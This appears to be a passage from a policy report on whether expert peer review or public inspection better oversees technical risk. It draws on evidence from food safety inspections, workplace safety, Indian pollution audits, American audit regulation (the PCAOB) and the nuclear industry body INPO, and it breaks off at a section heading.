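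Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, recruited 336 prominent scientists over three years to comment on randomly selected patent applications. The comments led examiners to search more, cite more scientific literature and grant fewer applications at the first decision. But the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than advocates of patent peer review had expected.

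Much of the cost came from rewriting the scientists' comments, which did not meet the office's requirements for submissions. The research team spent a great deal of time putting them in a form that examiners could use. An agency that wants outside scientists to review technical risk would probably need staff to do the same. In King County, by contrast, an inspector could apply a colleague's advice in the next kitchen without anyone rewriting it.

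These results also do not show that decisions improved. An applicant can answer a refusal with arguments or amendments, over any number of rounds, so the reduction in the initial grant rate may shrink or disappear later. A refusal is also an improvement only if the invention did not deserve a patent.

### How often experts agree

If two competent panels often reach different verdicts on the same design, the verdict depends partly on which panel reviews it. The best data on this come from scientific refereeing. Boudreau identified 52 published experiments that researchers ran inside the working review systems of journals, conferences and funding agencies. He concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know.

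Boudreau also argues that careful reviewers can disagree. Specialists near the frontier of a field have each spent years on particular methods and data, so they notice different parts of the same work. A corrosion engineer and a welding engineer could disagree about a pressure vessel, each for sound reasons. On this view, disagreement should be greatest for new technologies, for which the case for peer review over written rules is also strongest.

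*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* describes how the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers (2 × 0.23 × 0.77), so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They agreed much more on what to reject than on what to accept. About 77% of all papers failed the first committee, and about 11.5% of all papers failed the first but passed the second, so the second confirmed about 85% of the first's rejections.

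Safety review mostly filters out bad designs, so safety reviewers may well agree more often. But one panel's approval of a borderline design is weak evidence that the design is safe. If each panel catches 60% of novel hazards and their misses are independent, adding a second panel raises the share caught to 84%.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examines judgements closer to AI safety review. Experts compared 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and chose the better one in each. The paper estimates that a human judge would match the experts' choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI model matched 60%, but with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so its result was barely distinguishable from chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI models will make up for the shortage of qualified outside reviewers.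 However, the experts' choices are opinions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

### A checklist for the same inspectors

Written rules might work better if inspectors had a better form. King County unintentionally tested this in May 2005, when it adopted a new health code and a new score sheet. Inspectors had previously written down whatever violations they noticed. The new sheet required them to mark every critical item as "in" or "out" of compliance, but they still recorded the less critical items from memory.

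Ho and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. Most items in the code had changed in substance, but they found 15 that meant the same before and after, and on which inspectors had received no new training. They followed 37 inspectors through 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009. If the checklist worked as a reminder, citations of the critical items should have risen relative to the others. The average critical item was cited in 1.2% of inspections before and 1.1% after, and the average less critical item in 4.4% before and 4.2% after.

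Ho and colleagues still detected no effect from the checklist after allowing for differences between inspectors and between restaurants. Their estimates are compatible with an increase of at most roughly 15% in the odds of a citation. The checklist also did not make inspectors more consistent with one another.

The exception was the requirement that all food workers have safety training, which moved from the less critical group to the critical one and from near the bottom of the sheet to second place. Inspectors cited it in 7.5% of inspections before the change and 11% afterwards, although the requirement itself was the same. Ho and colleagues attribute the increase to the item's new prominence. This is reasonable, but it rests on a single item whose label, position and format all changed at once.

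It is also doubtful that the training requirement for food workers deserved the attention. Six others among the twenty largest American metropolitan areas require training for all food workers, and none of them classes the requirement as critical. Evidence is mixed on whether such training changes what workers do in the kitchen. Inspectors have limited time, so making one rule more prominent may draw them away from a more dangerous problem.

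The study's main weakness is that its inspectors may have been unusually reluctant to change their habits. In 2017, the median member of the food programme had been in the job for 15 years. The gap in hand-washing citations shows that inspectors were missing violations, so the checklist had plenty of room to help. Ho and colleagues recommend shorter score sheets that concentrate on the greatest risks. As inspectors' forms grew over a century, the FDA's model food code also grew, from 21 pages in 1934 to 698 in 2009.

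### Random inspections in California

Neither of the King County studies measured harm to people. The best evidence on harm comes from workplace safety, where injuries are common enough to count. Comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces is normally misleading, because inspectors tend to visit after an accident. These workplaces often have lasting safety problems, which makes inspections look harmful, but injury rates also tend to fall back after a bad year, which makes inspections look effective.

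California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so a study based on logs could show injuries rising when only the record-keeping had improved.

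Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected firms relative to the others. Both results are statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8.3% to 51.3% for costs. Levine testified to Congress (2012) that the improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The inspected firms were no more likely to close; 4.4% did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

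Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved society $230,000 over five years in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings. That figure assumes that all injury costs fell by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the saving would still be about $83,000.

A US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate". This is more accurate than Levine's statement to Congress that the study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which pool it had drawn them from, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited, and the comparison group may have included firms they had skipped. Still, the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections,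 and it is hard to think of another cause that would have begun just when the inspector arrived.

The result supports the system of rules, inspectors and penalties as a whole, but does not show which part of it prevented the injuries. A firm might have fixed a cited violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety for a while. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees. It also did not measure how much better firms behave because an inspector might come, an effect that could be larger than that of the visits themselves.

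### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Inspectors in California worked for the state, but in many other systems the firm under examination hires its own auditor, as American companies do for their accounts. The western Indian state of Gujarat has used such a system since 1996 for plants that could cause heavy pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

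On paper, Gujarat's audit system already had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to include qualified members, renew their certificates every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

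Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the pollution readings. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and mostly gave them only a formal review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow them up.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. In each region, half the plants kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

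- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the cost of measuring and leave a modest profit.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the existing system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. When engineers measured the same places, they found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked in both halves of the trial at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

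Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). The reductions were concentrated at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. This fits the argument that outside reviewers need the support of a public authority that can impose penalties.

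This trial is the strongest evidence that reviewers chosen and paid by the client will suppress what they find, and that changing their incentives can largely stop it. But the trial made four changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that pay for accuracy helped on its own. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result.

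The auditors also had an easier task than most peer reviewers. They measured pollution against a numerical limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement a couple of weeks later. Checking whether a reviewer gave an honest opinion of a novel design requires another expert opinion, and the NeurIPS experiment shows that honest opinions often differ.

### Required inspections and discretionary ones

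Honest reports are of little use if inspectors visit the wrong plants. In a second trial in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random but still made its usual visits wherever it saw fit.

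Doubling inspections in Gujarat increased compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, and extreme violators were the ones that faced serious penalties. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it concentrated heavily on those it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten.

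The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less secure than a direct comparison between the two groups. The model assumes that the regulator uses what it knows about each plant to reduce pollution as much as possible. In a captured agency, officials could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting their friends' plants.

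Random inspections reduced injuries in California but achieved little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that Cal/OSHA drew its random sample from dangerous industries, so its inspections were already partly targeted. Another is that an ordinary violator in Gujarat had little to lose if an inspector caught it.

### Training, discretion and pay

King County gave its inspectors a checklist without extra training and saw no effect. A decade later it gave half its inspectors regular practice and discussion, and citations rose by nearly a fifth. The two studies used different methods and measured mostly different outcomes, but together they suggest that inspectors needed a shared understanding of the rules more than reminders of them. In the best-known study of surgical checklists, complications in eight hospitals fell from 11% to 7%. But those hospitals also received presentations, data on their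 own failures and visits from the researchers, so the checklist may account for only part of the improvement.

Ho and Sherman report that short courses for Indian police officers made crime victims more satisfied with the police, and that continuing education for doctors has small benefits, which are larger when the sessions are interactive. But peers are not always the best trainers. In two randomised experiments, professional or external coaches coached business students and other adults better than peers did. Peers may have done well in King County because nobody else knew the work as closely.

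In King County, inspectors improved when they had less freedom in how to score a violation, but in Gujarat inspections worked better when the regulator was free to decide where to go. These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Two restaurants with the same fault should get the same score, so variation between inspectors is error. Choosing which plant to visit draws on rumours, past readings and local knowledge that no rule could list in advance. A regulator can therefore standardise how its inspectors score violations while leaving them free to inspect where they suspect trouble.

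Paying people for accurate reports improves reporting when someone independent checks them, as in the audit trial. Rewarding results that are easy to count can do the opposite. American job-training centres whose performance was judged by how many trainees had work thirteen weeks later responded partly by changing the services they offered and by favouring applicants who already looked employable. Close colleagues also make poor monitors. Ho and Sherman reviewed trials of attendance schemes and found that some school heads falsely reported teachers as present, and that Indian health administrators let nurses claim more and more exempt days until the scheme lost its effect.

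The short trials could all have missed a decline like that. Ho followed his inspectors for a few months, and the Gujarat audit trial lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and plants to find ways round the new system. American audit firms reviewed one another for decades, so their record is better evidence of how such arrangements change over time.

### Why no trial covers catastrophes

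Catastrophes are too rare to study with trials like these. Suppose each plant in an industry has a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and peer review would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 plant-years with review and as many without. They would expect about 24 catastrophes in the first group and 47 in the second. In an industry of 400 plants, half of them reviewed, the trial would take about 235 years.

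Researchers can instead study minor failures and hope that whatever prevents them also prevents disasters. The California study slightly supports this idea because the cost of injuries fell proportionally more than their number, as would happen if inspections mainly prevented severe injuries. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and a catastrophe may come from a novel hazard, whereas even a severe injury to one worker is a familiar event with known causes.

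A more direct approach is to plant serious flaws in a design and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers have done this with journal referees by submitting papers with deliberate errors. The method measures detection without waiting for an accident, and nobody has to operate the faulty design. It would also show how often two panels miss the same flaws, and so whether a second review is worth paying for. But somebody has to think of each flaw before planting it, so even a reviewer who found them all might miss a hazard that nobody had imagined.

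## A natural experiment in the auditing of American companies

The auditing of American public companies offers the closest direct comparison between peer review and public inspection. Audit firms, which check companies' accounts for the benefit of investors, reviewed one another for almost 25 years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then gave the task to a new public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The firms and their work stayed largely the same, so researchers can compare what peers and inspectors reported, often about the same firm.

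The comparison is imperfect. Congress moved all auditors of public companies to the new system within a few years, changed other duties of companies at the same time, and acted just after frauds at Enron and WorldCom had made everyone more careful. Peers and inspectors also worked in much the same way, reading files and interviewing staff, and both judged firms against professional auditing standards. The evidence therefore bears more on who should judge firms than on whether written rules work better than expert judgement.

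### How firms reviewed one another

Peer review in accounting grew out of an effort to avoid government inspection. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) recounts that a congressional investigation proposed government inspections in 1976, after a series of accounting frauds. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme, but too few firms joined. After more scandals, the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), threatened to start its own inspections. Accountants still rejected compulsory review in a first vote, but accepted it in a second in January 1988. This is roughly what DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts of a profession that fears government action.

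A review team visited each firm every three years. It interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. It used these to judge the firm's system of quality control, which covered independence from clients, staff training, the choice of clients and the conduct of audits. The reviewers did not redo any audits, so a firm with tidy files and well-prepared staff could hide poor work. The AICPA also barred reviewers from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although those were among the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

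The team then published one opinion on the whole firm. Hilary and Lennox collected 1,001 of these opinions from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many public-company clients each firm gained or lost over the following year.

| Opinion | What the reviewers had found | Number of firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | More than a remote possibility that the firm had breached auditing standards | 507 | −0.3% |
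| Modified or adverse | Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Only seven of the 41 worst opinions were adverse. In one of them, five of the six audits that the reviewers examined were substandard.

Firms could choose who reviewed them. In the sample, 914 picked another audit firm, 73 used an association of accounting firms, and 14 asked the AICPA to appoint a team. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so. Firms had other ways to influence a review. In a survey that Löhlein cites, almost half of the reviewed firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had chosen which audits the reviewers would see.

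In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a clean peer review opinion to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents about its Enron audit. A reviewer who samples a large firm's audits can easily miss one bad client, so this case alone does not prove that Deloitte was lenient, but it helped persuade Congress to end the system. A former SEC chairman told the Senate that peer review was "too incestuous". The AICPA funded the profession's Public Oversight Board, which was meant to oversee the reviews, and cut off the money after a dispute about the board's powers.

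### Whether the opinions told clients anything new

Clients left audit firms that received bad opinions from reviewers, but they might have left anyway, because a company may notice that its auditor is careless long before any reviewer does. Hilary and Lennox tested this possibility in several ways.

The researchers first looked at the year before each opinion. If clients had already known which firms were weak, those firms should have been losing clients by then, but they found no significant link. They then sorted the weaknesses by whether a client could have seen them. Hidden weaknesses, such as a failure to keep a list of companies the firm's staff had to remain independent from, predicted changes in client numbers, while visible ones did not. Opinions also predicted which firms would gain clients, and a new client is less likely than an existing one to know a firm's faults already.

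Together, these tests are good evidence that clients learned something from the opinions, but the effect was small in absolute terms. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, and half started with at most one public client. Of the 41 firms with modified or adverse opinions, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain.

Hilary and Lennox separately tested whether the opinions were accurate. The SEC had taken action over misleading accounts at clients of 33 of the firms, and those firms were less likely to have clean opinions. Hilary and Lennox admit that the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate. They also could not count the faults that reviewers missed, or found but did not report. Reviewers reported serious weaknesses at only 4% of firms, which could be because most firms were sound or most reviewers were lenient.

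### Shopping for a reviewer

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found evidence that firms avoided strict reviewers. They examined 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) switched reviewers, compared with 32% of the other firms. A firm might switch after a bad opinion because it thought the reviewer's work was poor, but Lennox and Pittman also found weak statistical evidence that firms' decisions to switch or stay got them better opinions than the opposite decisions would have.

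Hilary and Lennox had already shown that reviewers were harsher when they competed with the firm under review, either because both were national firms or because their offices were within 50 miles of each other. A firm that wanted a favorable opinion could therefore look for a reviewer in another city. Harsher opinions are not necessarily more accurate, since a competitor may gain clients who leave after a bad opinion. Still, each firm with weaknesses had to write to the AICPA about how it would correct them, and no firm disputed the findings in its letter.

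The 14 teams that the AICPA appointed were also more likely to give unfavourable opinions. Any firm could ask for such a team, but only about one in seventy did. This suggests that the programme's main fault was letting firms choose their reviewers, rather than using practising auditors as reviewers. The trial in Gujarat, where auditors became more truthful once plants stopped choosing and paying them, supports this conclusion. But 14 reviews is a small sample, and Löhlein cites an older study that found no significant difference between the types of reviewer.

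After the PCAOB started inspecting, the AICPA continued peer review for audits of private companies, and firms with public clients could stay in the programme. Many stopped having reviews, and the number of reports that Lennox and Pittman could find fell from 316 in 2004 to 11 in 2007. Firms that had received bad opinions were the most likely to stop. A review programme that reports problems honestly tends to lose the firms that need it most when membership is optional.

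### What the public inspector reported

The PCAOB is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget and rules. Public companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, so no audit firm can cut off its funds. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest every three years. It chooses its own inspectors, who may not work for an audit firm at the same time, and it can discipline firms that break its rules.

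The PCAOB's inspectors evidently used the earlier peer reviews to visit the worst-rated firms first. Of the peer-reviewed firms they visited in 2004, 12% had a modified or adverse peer opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. The inspectors also reported more weaknesses at the firms that peers had criticised, so to that extent they and the peer reviewers agreed about which firms were bad.

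It is harder to say whether peer reviewers or PCAOB inspectors were stricter. Lennox and Pittman found that 54% of the PCAOB's first 545 reports listed at least one weakness. Hilary and Lennox found almost the same share, 55%, in their sample of peer reviews, but most of those weaknesses were only possible breaches of the standards. The PCAOB listed an audit only if the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts. The inspectors look much tougher if only faults that serious are counted. But the counts are not directly comparable, because an inspector's report lists each faulty audit, whereas peer reviewers reported faults that affected the firm's work as a whole.

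Lennox and Pittman found no significant link between the weaknesses the PCAOB reported at an audit firm and the clients the firm gained or lost over the next year. The result was the same for the most serious weaknesses and for the largest firms, whose reports newspapers covered.

The form of the reports probably explains this. They gave no overall grade and, for the largest firms, omitted the number of audits inspected, so readers could not tell whether ten faulty audits came from a sample of twenty or of several hundred. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm corrects the problem within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman found that clients had responded mainly to the peer reviews' overall grades and criticisms of quality control, both of which the PCAOB leaves out. They concluded that the public knew less about audit firms under the new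 system than under the old one.

One argument for the secrecy is that firms have a strong reason to fix a fault, and less reason to fight the finding, if fixing it within a year keeps the criticism private. But the secrecy also prevents clients from punishing firms that keep developing new faults. Löhlein also describes two later studies in which clients were more likely to dismiss auditors with poor PCAOB reports, so clients may not have ignored the reports altogether.

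### Whether audits improved

A change in clients shows only what clients believed about an auditor. Gunny and Zhang, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, looked instead at the accounts that the auditors had approved. They used four signs of a weak audit:

- The client's profits depended unusually heavily on accounting estimates, as opposed to cash received.
- The client later had to correct its accounts.
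- The client's profits just reached the figure that stock analysts had forecast, which can mean that managers adjusted them.
- The auditor rarely warned that a client might go out of business.

They found that PCAOB reports could distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer opinions could. In Löhlein's account of the published version, the result came from seriously deficient reports and did not extend to the warnings about going out of business.

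This is the best evidence that the public inspectors judged more accurately than peers, but it has weaknesses. An inspection can cause a company to correct its accounts. Lennox and Pittman cite another study in which this happened in 22 of a sample of 316 PCAOB reports. Some of the inspectors' apparent accuracy may therefore come from their own effect on the accounts. The comparison also put peer review at a disadvantage, because so few peer opinions were bad that any link with audit quality would be hard to detect. Some other evidence supports peer review. Löhlein describes a study of an insurer's records in which audit firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews had more trouble with malpractice claims.

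*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured investors' trust in company accounts by how strongly share prices reacted to an earnings surprise of a given size. When a company announces profits of 10 cents a share more than analysts expected, its share price should rise further if investors believe the figure than if they suspect someone has manipulated it.

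Gipper and colleagues had to separate the effect of inspections from everything else that changed after Enron. They compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. They also compared clients of small audit firms that had been inspected with clients of those that had not, since the PCAOB took three years to reach them all. In both comparisons, share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in profits once the inspections had begun. The effect also appeared among companies exempt from the Act's costly rule on auditing internal controls, so the rule cannot explain it.

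The phased introduction of inspections makes this study the closest of the group to a true natural experiment, and its evidence on cause and effect the most convincing. But investors' trust could rise without audits getting better. Two of the three researchers held positions with the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and one as an economic adviser. The researchers do not claim that the benefits of inspection exceeded its costs.

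### How the findings fit together

These results mostly concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hilary and Lennox, like Lennox and Pittman, measured whether clients changed auditors. Gunny and Zhang measured the quality of the accounts, and Gipper and colleagues measured investors' confidence in accounts generally. A client can act on a published grade even if the grade is a poor guide to the accounts. An inspector can improve a firm's audits in private without giving clients a reason to change auditors. Investors can trust audited accounts more in general without being able to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

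Both studies tested whether peer opinions reflected audit quality. Hilary and Lennox found a link between the opinions and SEC enforcement, while Gunny and Zhang found none with their four signs of audit quality. A likely explanation is that reviewers could recognise the worst firms but not rank the rest. Similarly, the two committees in the NeurIPS experiment agreed more on which papers to reject than on which to accept.

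For technical risk, the accounts are a better guide than the clients' behaviour, because a safety review is meant to make the plant safer, not to help customers choose. The evidence from the accounts moderately favours the public inspector. The system did lose something useful when it stopped publishing grades, but public inspection didn't require this, since Congress could have let the PCAOB publish an overall opinion as peer reviewers did.

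### Expertise and independence

Peer reviewers were practising partners and managers who used current auditing methods every day. PCAOB inspectors had left public practice after an average of 12 years. The accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, whom Lennox and Pittman quote, wrote that the PCAOB had "traded-off expertise for perceived independence" and called the trade-off very significant.

Some evidence suggests that the loss was real. Löhlein describes individual cases in which inspectors overlooked the riskiest parts of an audit or reached wrong conclusions because they lacked experience in the client's industry. In another study, most partners at large firms thought the inspectors understood their methods less well than the firms' internal reviewers did. But these are the views of people under inspection, and the firms with the worst results complained most. Otherwise, audit firms tended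 to describe the inspectors in surveys as knowledgeable and fair.

Independent inspection also had measurable benefits, because audit firms could not switch to a gentler inspector. Many weak firms stopped auditing public companies rather than face an independent inspector. According to Löhlein, almost half of the small audit firms left this market between 2002 and 2004, and those that left tended to be the worse ones. Investors were probably better off without them, though companies had fewer auditors to choose from.

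Auditing methods change slowly, so a former practitioner can remain a competent judge for years. Relying on former practitioners would work less well in a field where an inspector's knowledge went out of date within a year or two. There, it would make more sense to keep practising reviewers but have a public body assign them, which would remove the worst incentive without losing current knowledge.

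### The PCAOB in late 2026

*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, planned to change both its inspections and QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The standard was due to take effect on 15 December (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). In September the board voted to ease it (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to stop requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control.

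The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Ayres and Braithwaite, who wanted third parties to watch regulators, would probably see this as a mistake. But the PCAOB has not given up on sanctions. In November it set up five specialist units in its enforcement division, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

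One possible reason for easing the requirements is that audits have improved. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results in the latest reports on the six largest firms. But results also improved under peer review, when the average number of weaknesses in an unmodified opinion fell from about three in the early 1980s to about one by the time of the Enron scandal. *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (Löhlein, LSE Business Review, 2016) warns that firms may simply learn what inspectors look for and prepare their files accordingly, and adds that nobody had yet shown that public inspection reduced the risk of a major scandal. Peltzman's version of capture theory would also predict the changes of 2026, because few voters are still thinking about auditors more than twenty years after Enron.

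### How a failed audit differs from an accident

A failed audit can ruin investors and employees, but a company can correct its accounts and a court can order compensation, whereas nobody can reverse an explosion. Audit failures are also common enough to count, which made these studies possible, and most of them involve known kinds of error. An overseer that is good at finding missing evidence in a file may be no better than its predecessor at recognising a novel hazard in a reactor.

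Both systems examined audits after the firm had finished them. That is a reasonable way to improve next year's audits, but a safety reviewer often has to find faults before a plant starts up.

Auditing also differs from plant safety in that the worst audit failures usually involve a client who is deliberately deceiving the auditor, so a reviewer has to judge whether the auditor was suspicious enough. Physical hazards such as corrosion involve no deceit, although a plant's managers might conceal them.

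Finally, audit firms had less to lose from one another's failures than the operators of dangerous plants often do. When Andersen collapsed, its rivals took over so many of its clients that Hilary and Lennox had to exclude those clients from their figures. The whole profession lost its right to regulate itself, but the surviving firms kept their business. By contrast, an accident at one nuclear power station can lead the public to demand the closure of all of them.

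## The record of peer review in nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and American electricity companies discovered how much one accident could harm them all. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, counted 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence after the accident. High costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed.

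The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident wanted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to set strict standards, and it told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. The NRC kept its legal powers and still checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO judges plants against more demanding standards that the industry helps to write. Other industries, including offshore drilling, have since looked to INPO as a model, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) does the same for frontier AI.

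### How INPO evaluates a plant

Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, many of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

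*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest public description of an INPO evaluation. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, if possible, a real start-up or shutdown. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president took up to two more weeks. INPO did not write the reports as checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

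INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, a slightly larger share had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Executives whose plants had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The head of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units.

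The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves and charges less for those with top grades. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left would have to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none had tried by 2011. At that time the insurer could read the grades only at INPO's office, but members have since told INPO to give the insurer copies of the full reports.

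A plant with problems must write down how it will fix them, and INPO checks whether it does. INPO may send experts from better plants to help, and it watches the weakest plants much more closely. If a utility still does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which would put its insurance at risk. These steps are close to the pyramid of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, except that a private body runs it.

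Since 2011, INPO has begun following each plant's data continuously, and in 2021 it replaced every second full evaluation with a visit whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. This saves effort at good plants, but outsiders now look less thoroughly at a plant whose problems have not yet shown up in the data.

The system meets several conditions that the audit profession's peer review did not. INPO assembles the team, so a plant cannot choose a lenient reviewer, and no utility has ever left the programme. The main drawback is secrecy. Unlike the audit firms' peer reviewers, INPO does not publish its opinions. It shows a plant's grade to rival executives and the insurer but not to the public, including people who live nearby, because it believes staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read the reports.

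### Rees on why utilities accepted INPO

The best-known explanation of INPO's influence comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees found that utilities worked in isolation before Three Mile Island. Afterwards, their executives believed that a disaster at any plant could close all the others, so every utility had a stake in how well the worst operator performed. The Price-Anderson Act adds to these shared losses through what the blogger Jack Devanney calls a "suicide pact", in which all reactor owners must contribute to compensation after a serious accident at one of them.

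Rees's explanation combines self-interest with an "industrial morality" that INPO built up over years of visits, meetings and training. Under this morality, people shared an idea of what a responsible person in each job at a plant would do. An executive who got a bad grade in front of his peers lost their respect as well as money on insurance.

In Rees's account, the threat of NRC action backed INPO's advice. For example, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several of the company's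 leaders lost their jobs in 1988.

Peach Bottom shows the limits of peer pressure at least as well as it shows INPO's power, though people in the industry took it as proof of that power. INPO knew about the problems for more than three years before the company changed its leaders, and the decisive step was an order that only the NRC could give. INPO still contributed criticism from other utilities, which the NRC could hardly have supplied alone and which the company could not dismiss as the work of officials who had never run a reactor.

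Another motive was to avoid stricter federal regulation, as in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues. But here the government was involved throughout, with NRC inspectors in the plants, so it is hard to say what INPO achieved by itself.

### Shutdowns and output

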